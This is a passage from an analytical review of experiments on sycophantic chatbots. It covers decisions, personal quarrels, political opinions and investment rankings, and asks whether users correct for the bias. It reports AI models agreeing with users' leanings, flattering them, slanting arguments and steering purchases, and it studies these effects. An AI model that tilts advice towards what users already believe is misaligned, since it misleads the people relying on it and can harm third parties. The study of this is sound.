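Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The researchers took all 30 from an earlier study by other economists and left out only one of its tasks, so they had little room to pick tasks likely to give a particular result. Seven had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. The rest depended on participants' preferences or on guesses about other people and the future, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of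 the decisions could affect participants' pay.

Before each decision, participants said which of two options they were leaning towards. They then decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot first, or talked to a more sycophantic chatbot first. Each participant made three or four decisions each way, in random order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but the more sycophantic one was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with a pre-written message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message but did so only 14% of the time, so the chatbot was nearly always told which option they favoured.

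To measure the tilt, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another AI model record which ones each chatbot raised. In the average conversation, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's. Human readers who checked a sample of conversations agreed with the AI model's coding 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

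For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann then subtracted the average decision of people leaning one way from the average decision of people leaning the other way. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, combined across all 30 tasks.

| | Gap between opposite leanings | Change from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1.03 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 (±0.07) |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (±0.07) |

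The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic one left the gap about where it would have been with no conversation at all. (The paper's text says that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 1.79 standard deviations in participants' first five tasks. This is a misprint for 0.179.)

One conversation shows how a chatbot that mostly agrees with users can still change someone's mind. A participant was leaning towards doing many paid counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot said this could bring in more money but that repetitive work gets tiring, and it calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 and take 20 to 40 minutes. The participant then chose to do ten.

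The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the narrowing was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, which asked how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one or two results like that would turn up by chance.

But the 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating goes on to cooperate, a conversation that confuses a few people can only lower that group's average, which narrows the gap even though nobody has learned anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with participants' certainty about which option was best, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13. In the other 27 tasks, most decisions were far from the ends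 of the scale, so confusion is a less likely explanation. Confusion also wouldn't explain why people's answers became more accurate.

### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, recruiting them through the mailing lists of three academic societies in experimental economics, the psychology of judgment, and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart in their decisions. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least 0.13, the figure Conlon and Schwardmann used for this comparison. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers, as did senior and junior researchers.

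Most of the experts who predicted convergence expected it for the wrong reason. They thought sycophancy would backfire because blatant agreement would make people suspicious and lead them to reconsider. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought people even closer together, but it did the opposite. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that adding sycophancy would work against this.

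The survey asked about sycophancy before it asked about decisions, which probably made the experts more pessimistic. Their forecasts are evidence against the suspicion that Conlon and Schwardmann chose tasks in which nobody would have expected sycophancy to do harm, but they don't show whether users discount the AI's advice.

### Whether the chatbots were typical

Of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, about 74% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its second chatbot. These models came from 17 companies and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. On this evidence, the ordinary chatbot is a fair stand-in for what companies sell, and the second is more sycophantic than any of their products. If the experiment's chatbots had been unusually balanced, we could have learned little from it about the products people use.

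The comparison is better for ranking models than for measuring how sycophantic they are in use. It covers only the first reply, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that most sycophantic failures come later in a conversation. In 27% of cases, the reply was coded as having no argument for either side, and the researchers counted it as evenly balanced, which pulls the scores towards neutral. The ordinary chatbot's first replies were about as one-sided when the researchers stopped telling it that it was taking part in a study, and when they removed an instruction to keep its replies short, so neither instruction seems to have mattered.

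### Discounting or useful information

Conlon and Schwardmann infer from these results that users discount the agreement they have come to expect. Adding sycophancy changed people's decisions, so they were not ignoring the chatbot's slant. Yet the ordinary chatbot was also slanted, and people who used it converged. They argue that people move towards their own leaning only when a chatbot agrees with them more than they expect, as the second, more sycophantic chatbot did. As further support, they cite the finding that less frequent AI users converged less.

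If the advice contained useful information, the same results could occur without users discounting it, as happened with the two café owners who took the chatbot's messages literally. Whether the participants did the same depends on how much weight they gave the advice. The experiment can't show this, because the chatbots mostly gave arguments and nobody knows how many standard deviations of tilt an extra supportive argument adds.

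Suppose the second chatbot's tilt was twice the first one's. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's measures implies roughly this, since the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it suited the user's leaning, and the other chatbot was 59 points more likely. Under the formula from the café example, either of two very different kinds of user would then have produced the observed gaps.

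| | Users who subtract the ordinary chatbot's tilt | Users who subtract nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the advice | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary chatbot's tilt | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| More sycophantic chatbot's tilt | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Gap after the ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gap after the more sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Users who don't correct for bias would fit the data if they give the advice more attention and the advice is less biased. Any mixture of users who correct and users who don't would also fit.

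There is good evidence that the conversations were informative. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a right answer. The gap between opposite leanings also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts, and when it mentioned a number close to the right answer. But the more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Some of the convergence lost with this chatbot may therefore be due to less informative advice, rather than to users taking its extra agreement at face value.

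A user who expects a chatbot to favor their view should give more weight to its arguments against that view, just as an investor should take more notice when an analyst who nearly always says "buy" says "sell". Participants showed no sign of doing this. Each additional supporting argument was associated with a gap about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing argument with a gap about 0.24 narrower, so supporting arguments seemed to count for at least as much. This is weak evidence against discounting, because it is only a correlation and what participants wrote affected which arguments the chatbot raised. Participants could also have counted every argument equally and still subtracted a fixed amount from the total, as the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model do.

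Talking to a chatbot also gives people time to think, and that alone might have moderated their decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt this, because longer conversations did not narrow the gap more. But every conversation had to last between two and a half and four minutes, so differences in length could hardly have had a visible effect. A better test would have included a group that spent three minutes reconsidering the decision without a chatbot.

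### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues, who audited 11 models for sycophancy, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, and the results suggest that sycophancy is harmful. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from forum posts in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their actions or, like the forum's readers, judged them to be in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

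In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the participant had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. The table gives the difference between the endorsed group and the criticized group, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
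|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People's messages to the other person also changed. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people could compare the chatbot's opinion with their own memories. It is also harder to tell whether these participants were misled. Some who came away feeling they were in the right may have been correct, since the researchers steered them towards fairly minor and ambiguous disputes, and no forum had voted on who was at fault.

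In the second experiment, an AI model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who believed that the reply came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, yet it changed their view of the conflict just as much. They were more sceptical of the adviser in general, but their judgments showed no correction for the direction of its bias.

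These results are hard to interpret mainly because the experiments had no comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. In the third experiment, the published figures imply average ratings of about 5.2 after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. If participants would have rated themselves 5.2 without advice, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the critical one lowered their ratings by about a point. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, sycophancy accounts for the whole difference.

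### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 Americans talk to chatbots about contested political issues. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group talked to the model with no special instructions, a second to a model instructed to validate their views, and a third to a model instructed to question them. The control group discussed owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

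Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a chatbot that validated people made their attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. A chatbot that challenged people made their attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. The model without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected.

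The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the comparison. An experiment that compared only the validating chatbot with the challenging one would have found a difference of 5.0 points, nearly half of it because the challenging chatbot made people more moderate. If the one-point difference in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations about quarrels divides in the same way, sycophancy accounts for about half a point of it. That is a guess from one subject to another, but half a point is more plausible than zero or the full point.

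Iyer interprets the null result for the uninstructed model as a sign that it was not sycophantic. The model could also have been both mildly sycophantic and informative, like the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

A third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information by having some chatbots back up their agreement or disagreement with facts and others use none. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots used facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while the one-sided choice of facts moved opinions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments likewise predicted people's decisions best, followed by agreement and then flattery. Cheng and colleagues also found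 that their sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Users who learn to ignore compliments therefore correct for only the less important part of the bias.

### Why the results differ

| | Outcome | Comparison | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot instructed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, mostly about money | No conversation | Gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations | No significant change |
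| Rathje and colleagues | Political attitudes | Conversation about pets | Not significantly more extreme | More extreme by 2.7 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right in one's own conflict | Chatbot that disapproved | Not tested | Higher by 1.0 point out of 7 |

The three sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Two of them compared using an ordinary chatbot with getting no advice on the question, and neither found that the chatbot increased divisions between people. The harmful effects came from chatbots instructed to agree. This matters less for Cheng and colleagues' experiments than it might seem, because their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The chatbot they compared it with, which was instructed to disapprove, was less typical.

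The results also differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Besides recording decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how sure they were that the best decision lay on the side they had been leaning towards. The more sycophantic chatbot made them surer, widening the gap on this question by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no average effect on their decisions. Feeling in the right about a quarrel, or certain about gun control, is closer to this confidence than to a choice about how many jobs to take on. If Conlon and Schwardmann had asked only about confidence, their more sycophantic chatbot would have looked harmful too. Greater confidence may still affect later choices, for example if people who feel sure don't ask for a second opinion.

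The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. A chatbot can give users new facts about tax brackets or share funds, and those facts move people with opposite leanings towards the same answer. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account of what happened. It can still offer general advice and suggest how the other person might feel, but it has less information to offset the bias. People may also care more about being in the right in a quarrel than about being right about a tax bill.

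Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between types of task, which seems to count against this, but their estimates for individual types are imprecise. In tasks with a moral side, such as sharing money, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations (margin of error 0.14), compared with 0.16 in the other tasks. The result for the moral tasks is compatible with a worthwhile narrowing, no change, or a slight widening. These tasks are the closest in the experiment to a personal conflict, though none involved anyone the participant knew. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may entrench people more in matters tied to their identity.

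Participants' opinions of the chatbots are harder to reconcile with discounting, because someone who believes advice is unbiased has no reason to discount it. Rathje and colleagues report that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view. In the second experiment, the replies also had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

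People might still have learned to give little weight to a chatbot's approval without calling it biased, and "biased" may suggest a political agenda to someone who has just discussed gun control. Conlon and Schwardmann report no measure of how slanted their participants thought the chatbots were. If those participants also thought the ordinary chatbot was fair, they probably trusted it, and their views moved closer together because most of what it told them was useful.

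## Which users correct more

Averages can hide large differences between people, as they did in Enke's experiment with hidden numbers. If chatbot users also differ widely, the finance research suggests that it is the sophisticated ones who correct for bias.

The evidence so far doesn't show that less sophisticated users fail to correct for systematic bias in AI advice. Frequent AI users, people who know the subject and people who have had training respond differently from other users, but mostly in how much they rely on the advice. Few of the experiments could have shown whether anyone was discounting it for bias.

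### People who use AI often

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,029 participants said they used AI tools at least weekly and 481 said they used them less often. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each chatbot changed the gap between people with opposite leanings.

| | Used AI at least weekly | Used AI less often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.26 (±0.09) | −0.10 (±0.11) |
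| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.03 (±0.09) | −0.03 (±0.12) |

With the ordinary chatbot, the gap narrowed nearly three times as much among frequent users as among less frequent users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that less frequent users are naive about sycophancy.

The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Suppose one pair of café owners expects 20 cents less sycophancy than another pair, and everyone gives the chatbot's advice a weight of a half. Each naive owner then ends up 10 cents too far towards their own side, so the gap between the two naive owners is 20 cents wider than it should be, whichever chatbot they use. If naivety explained the difference between frequent and infrequent users, that difference should have been about the same with both chatbots, but it was 0.16 with the ordinary chatbot and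 zero with the more sycophantic one.

A difference in reliance fits the results better. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the effects of the useful information and the sycophancy roughly cancelled out, so it made little difference how much weight people gave the advice. With the ordinary chatbot, the information had the larger effect, so people who relied on the advice more also converged more.

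Adding sycophancy also widened the gap more for frequent users, by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the others. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the size of this increase depends only on how much weight people give the advice, which would mean frequent users give it three to four times as much. That ratio is very rough, because the 0.06 could easily be zero or twice as large, and the paper doesn't test the comparison. Still, it suggests that frequent users trust the chatbot more rather than recognize its bias better. They also rated their conversations as more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations, and more enjoyable, by 0.49.

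Frequent users may also ask better questions. Nearly everyone sent the pre-written first message, but participants typically wrote three or four more. A frequent user might have used these to ask for a calculation or a counterargument. Better questions would lead to better advice, and people could then converge without discounting the advice at all.

Comparing participants by whether they use AI for advice on personal decisions gives more support to discounting. Among the 834 who said they did, decisions still converged by 0.11 with the more sycophantic chatbot, while other people's moved apart by 0.07 (p = 0.01 for the difference). The extra sycophancy had only half as much effect on these users, yet with the ordinary chatbot they converged at least as much as the others. Lower reliance alone can't explain both facts, because it would have reduced their convergence with the ordinary chatbot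 too. The model can explain both only if these users also expected more sycophancy. This is plausible because Pulipaka and colleagues found that AI models failed most often in conversations about family and friends.

But this is one of six results, because the paper compares participants by three kinds of AI use, separately for each of the two chatbots. People who ask a chatbot about personal matters may also differ from others in ways unrelated to what they have learned from it.

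In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked people directly how much they knew about AI. The 299 participants, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, discussed political questions with a version of GPT-3.5 that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. Nobody told them about the slant. In one task they played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The biased versions swayed members of both parties. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

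The slant had slightly less influence on people who said they knew more about AI. They probably relied on the AI less rather than correcting for its slant, because the slant was as likely to be conservative as liberal, and they could not have worked out which from general knowledge of AI. A participant who assumed that all chatbots lean liberal would have resisted the liberal version but followed the conservative one even more.

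Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were influenced no less than those who did not, so there is no sign that people who noticed the slant during the conversation corrected for it. This is only a correlation, though, and the people whom the chatbot pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice.

### People who have had training

A lesson might teach people to correct for AI's bias if using AI doesn't reliably do so. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed a 15-minute game in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and learn to pick the responses that people prefer. The game also shows them how a model can pick up stereotypes and how it can use emotion or personal details to persuade.

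The researchers had 274 American adults either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to get a donation for a children's charity, get money for no particular reason, or steer them towards a "Featured" hotel. The payments were imaginary.

The game reduced the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. It also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire from 51 to 55 out of 70. But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, so the knowledge the questionnaire measured doesn't explain the effect. Neither does trust in AI, which fell by similar amounts in both groups.

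Players may have become warier of chatbots in general. Their resistance rose in all three situations, including the request for charity. Someone who had learned to discount would have considered each chatbot's purpose and adjusted accordingly. Fan and colleagues accept that the game seems to build a general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than video watchers did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no reason for asking ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, and the paper reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

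The hotel chatbot is the closest of the three to a biased adviser, because it recommended products while favouring some of them. Players rated it as more truthful than video watchers did (6.2 versus 5.3). People who had learned to see the bias in its recommendations would probably have rated it as less truthful.

Other lessons have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk and colleagues' training against sycophancy did not improve people's final rankings.

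Relying on incorrect answers is also a different problem from failing to correct for biased ones. A student who learns to check facts can catch a wrong answer without knowing which way the chatbot is biased. A one-sided argument could still mislead that student, because every fact in it may be true.

### People who know the subject

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 American investors rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The investors then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a particular ranking throughout, before ranking them again. The researchers compared 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert.

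| | Beginner or intermediate | Advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52% | 39% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking, out of 4 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| How influenced they felt, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Average gain in confidence, in points out of 100 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Trust in the AI's ethics and sincerity, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The first two differences could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the study, though the other three are less likely to be. This weakens the apparent similarity to the pattern from finance, where novices follow the advice and experts are more cautious.

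A bigger problem for the comparison with finance is that the AI's advice wasn't systematically biased. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking in advance, using each of the six possible orders equally often, whatever the participant had chosen. The AI therefore didn't favour any company on average, and it didn't lean towards or away from the participant's opinion. Since there was no systematic bias to correct for, the study measured how much participants relied on the advice, not their ability to correct for bias.

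Novices may also have been right to rely on the AI more. In the café example, the correct weight on the advice was a half, but it falls to a third for an owner whose own guess is better, with a variance of 1 instead of 2. Experts would therefore move less towards the advice than novices, even if both groups understood the adviser perfectly. The researchers had chosen companies that could reasonably go in any order, so moving towards the AI's ranking wasn't a mistake in itself.

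The experts' higher trust in the AI supports this explanation. If they had held back because they suspected bias, they would probably have thought the AI less sincere than the novices did. More likely, they trusted it well enough but trusted their own judgment more.

The gain in confidence is more worrying. Novices gained twice as much confidence as experts from the AI's recommendation, which carried no information about which company was best because the researchers had assigned its ranking by rotation. The novices had no way of knowing this, and thinking through the evidence may have justified some of their extra confidence.

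In half the conversations, the AI also tied its arguments to personal details such as the participant's job, age, income or values. This raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, though the AI used the same evidence and made the same recommendation. Participants who got these tailored arguments felt more influenced but didn't trust the AI any less.

Experience didn't seem to protect people from the tailoring, but only 44 of the more experienced investors received it, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also included no complete beginners, because all participants had to have invested in the stock market before.

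### Education and reasoning skill

Participants with better school grades made smaller errors in Enke's experiment, but nobody has clearly shown the same for AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is large enough to give some indication, but their paper doesn't break down the results by education.

Their sample also had too few less sophisticated users. About 59% of participants had at least a four-year degree, compared with 34% of American adults. Before the tasks began, the researchers screened out the 13.6% of entrants who got four or more attention or comprehension questions wrong. Screening out careless answers is sensible, but people who struggle to follow a task are probably also less likely to work out how an adviser might be slanting its advice. If such people correct less, the public as a whole corrects less for bias than the experiment suggests.

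More than 600 participants did not have a four-year degree, so Conlon and Schwardmann could run the comparison with data they already have. It would be worth doing for both chatbots, since the results by frequency of use looked quite different once the second was included.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments on personal conflicts that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophancy, not just vulnerable or technologically naive users. The average effect of sycophancy hardly changed when they adjusted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, or when they allowed the effect to vary with each of these traits.

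This is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to a small group, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally affected. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so adjusting for education should leave the average effect about the same even if sycophancy affects less educated people twice as much. Allowing the effect to vary between groups is a better test, but it needs many participants. The live experiment had 800, and the average effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right was 1.03 points. A comparison of the effects in two equal halves of that sample would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points. If sycophancy affected one half a third more than the other, the experiment would probably not detect the difference.

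The comparison with a disapproving chatbot also makes it hard to compare groups of users. If the difference between the two chatbots had been larger for less educated people, it could have meant that they were more easily flattered or that they were more willing to accept criticism, which would often have been the better response in these conflicts.

Fisher and colleagues likewise added education, income and age to their analysis one at a time, and found that none made a significant difference to the results. This has the same limitation, because it mainly tests whether the average effect survives. Fan and colleagues found that neither education nor self-rated experience and expertise with AI predicted whom the chatbot persuaded. With each step up in education, the estimated odds of being persuaded rose by 9%, but the true figure could be anything from a 12% fall to a 36% rise.

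These results are compatible with few people correcting enough, whatever their education, but also with a moderate advantage for the better educated. Years of schooling are only a rough measure of reasoning skill, so a test of numeracy or logical reasoning would be more informative.

### Telling discounting from reliance

Unlike in most of these experiments, investors in the finance research saw the same rating, such as "strong buy", from analysts with different incentives, so researchers could test whether people responded to the source of the advice. An equivalent test for AI would give people the same advice from a more biased and a less biased system.

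Some of the advice also has to be higher than people's own estimates, and some lower. Suppose a buyer guesses that a bicycle is worth $60 and normally moves halfway towards an adviser's figure. The adviser is either independent or works for the seller and adds $10 to the figure. The table compares two ways of reacting to the seller's adviser.

| | Adviser says $80 | Adviser says $40 |
|---|---|---|
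| Independent adviser | $70 | $50 |
| Seller's adviser, buyer subtracts $10 first | $65 | $45 |
| Seller's adviser, buyer moves only a quarter of the way | $65 | $55 |

An experiment that used only high figures couldn't distinguish the buyer who discounts from the buyer who is merely distrustful, because both end up at $65 when the adviser's figure is $80. If the figure is $40, the distrustful buyer largely ignores it and stays near $60. The buyer who discounts goes lower than with an independent adviser, because a low figure is stronger evidence of a low value when it comes from an adviser who usually exaggerates.

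To test this with commercial steering, researchers could use two shopping assistants, one that earns commission on a sponsor's products and one that earns none. They would pick questions on which both assistants gave the same answer, and truthfully tell each participant that the answer came from one or the other. Half the answers should favour the sponsor's product and half a rival's. A user who corrects for the commission will be less impressed when the commissioned assistant recommends the sponsor's product than when the other assistant does, and more impressed when it recommends the rival's. A user who merely distrusts the commissioned assistant will be less impressed in both cases.

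For sycophancy, the two sources could be a chatbot that has seen the user's opinion and one that hasn't. A user who corrects for the bias will give less weight to agreement from the chatbot that has seen their opinion than to agreement from the other, and more weight to disagreement. A user who just distrusts the first chatbot will give less weight to both its agreement and its disagreement.

Explaining the bias to participants tests whether they can work out the adjustment and make it, but not whether experienced users already know about the bias. To test that, researchers could leave out the explanation and ask people how likely the chatbot would have been to support them if they had favoured the other option. A user who thinks it would probably have supported them either way has understood the problem. Researchers could then compare the answers with scores on a subject quiz, a quiz about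 chatbots and a reasoning test, which would measure each kind of sophistication separately.

Some experiments come close to testing for discounting. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) studied 149 people in India and the United States and found that they relied less on a writing assistant when it was described as having values. But a distrustful buyer would also rely on it less. A test of discounting would have to check whether people moved their writing away from the particular values they attributed to the assistant. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared an unlabelled sycophantic AI with three labelled versions. As the title indicates, the warnings changed what people thought of the AI, but it still influenced them about as much.

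Researchers at MIT are running an experiment, described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, in which they shift the AI's answers towards the user's belief and add flattery and reassurance. They also ask people how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they recognise. If the researchers know the size of the shift, they can calculate how much weight people give the advice and how much they correct for it. The confidence ratings could help to separate people who rely on the AI because they are unsure of themselves from people who haven't realised that it is agreeing with them.

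## Who bears the loss

Two people who correct for bias by the same amount can lose very different amounts from it, because one may rely on the advice more than the other. Whether either would have done better without advice also depends on how good their own guess was, so the person who loses more from the bias may not be the one who would have done better without the advice.

### The cost of the tilt and the value of the advice

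Suppose an appraiser adds $15 to every honest estimate of a bicycle's value, and neither a novice nor an expert subtracts anything. Let δ be the part of the tilt that a buyer fails to subtract, which here is the whole $15. As in the café example, σu² measures how unreliable the buyer's own guess is, and σa² how unreliable the adviser's honest estimate is. A buyer who thinks the advice is unbiased should move towards it by the fraction

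w = σu² ÷ (σu² + σa²)

The buyer's final error then has three parts: (1 − w) times the error in their own guess, w times the adviser's random error, and w times δ. If the two random errors are unrelated, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²σu² + w²σa² + w²δ² = wσa² + w²δ²

On the right, wσa² is the error that would remain if the advice had no tilt, and w²δ² is the loss due to the tilt. A buyer who took no advice would have an expected squared error of σu². Untilted advice improves on that by σu² − wσa², which equals w²(σu² + σa²). Tilted advice is therefore worse than none only when

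δ² > σu² + σa²

In the table, errors are in units of $10 and δ is 1.5. The adviser's honest estimate is typically off by $10, so σa² is 1. The novice's own guess is typically off by $20 and the expert's by $5.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the advice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Squared error with no advice | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Squared error with untilted advice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Loss due to the tilt | 1.44 | 0.09 |
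| Squared error with tilted advice | 2.24 | 0.29 |

The novice loses 16 times as much to the tilt as the expert does. She is still much better off asking the appraiser, because the advice lowers her typical error from $20 to about $15. The expert loses little to the tilt, but he would do slightly better on his own, because the advice raises his typical error from $5 to about $5.40.

Only the expert's low reliance on the appraiser protects him. If he followed the appraiser's advice completely, his squared error would be 3.25, thirteen times what it would be without advice.

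Sycophancy is more harmful than this formula implies, because it pushes people in the direction of their own mistakes. A sycophantic adviser gives a figure that is too high to a buyer who overrates a bicycle and too low to one who underrates it. If the $15 bias is always in the same direction as the buyer's own error, and those errors follow a bell curve, the expected squared error gains an extra term, 2w(1 − w)δ × 0.8σu, where 0.8σu is the average size of the buyer's error. The novice's expected squared error then rises from 2.24 to 3.01 and the expert's from 0.29 to 0.48.

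The level of bias at which advice becomes worse than none also falls, from $22 to about $19 for the novice and from $11 to about $3.50 for the expert. Real thresholds are probably less extreme, since some people already lean in the right direction but not far enough, and biased advice helps them by pushing them further.

A chatbot that reports the midpoint between the user's guess and its own honest estimate does less damage. The novice's squared error would be 1.60, compared with 0.80 with the honest estimate, and the expert's would be 0.21, compared with 0.20. The novice again bears nearly all of the loss, but neither user would do better without the chatbot.

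These calculations cover only the user's own errors. Cheng and colleagues found that people apologised less often after a sycophantic reply. Part of that loss fell on the person who didn't get the apology, who may never have used a chatbot.

### Who lost money to misleading analysts

Researchers can use stock prices to estimate some of these losses in dollars. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts’ Misleading Behavior*, studied 50 cases from a settlement between American regulators and large investment banks. Regulators alleged that analysts had misled the public about particular companies between 1999 and 2002. Much of the evidence came from private emails in which the analysts contradicted their published views.

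The researchers attributed trades of under 1,000 shares to individuals and trades of over 10,000 shares to institutions. For each day of the misleading period, they took the number of shares each group bought in trades it initiated, subtracted the number it sold in such trades, and multiplied the result by the change in price from that day to the end of the period. By this measure, individuals lost $2.2 billion and institutions $845 million, although institutions traded more.

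These figures alone can't establish the transfer of wealth from individuals to institutions that De Franco and colleagues describe, because both groups lost. Every purchase has a seller, so the gains must have gone to traders the measure omits, such as those who filled the orders or made mid-sized trades. Other data suggest that institutions were among the winners. Their share of ownership fell by 4.8 percentage points over the misleading period but rose by 1.5 points in similar companies. Short selling also increased, by about 1.7% of all shares.

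It is also unclear how much of the $2.2 billion the misleading advice caused. Individuals were already buying more than they sold in the three months before the misleading period, at about the same rate as during it. De Franco and colleagues suggest that they were following earlier positive ratings, but they may just have liked technology shares. The cases were probably extreme as well, since regulators chose them after the companies' share prices had collapsed.

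It is also unclear whether institutions did better because they discounted the ratings. De Franco and colleagues think it more likely that analysts tipped off selected clients. Their main evidence is that the number of institutions holding each stock fell by about 21 on average, while the average holding per institution hardly changed. Ownership also fell more, by 10.7 points, in the 16 cases where regulators had documented that an analyst shared negative views privately. Hirshleifer and colleagues also inferred private tips from later data.

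The evidence for tip-offs isn't decisive. A fund that recognized on its own that the rating was biased might also have sold its whole holding, and the gap between individuals' and institutions' losses was no larger in the 16 documented cases than in the full set. But if tip-offs do explain most of the gap, we can learn little from these losses about who is good at discounting biased ratings.

The comparison with AI works best for commercial steering, where the sponsor receives the money a user overspends. When a chatbot encourages someone to open a café that then fails, no one else necessarily benefits from the loss.

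### Where bad human advice concentrates

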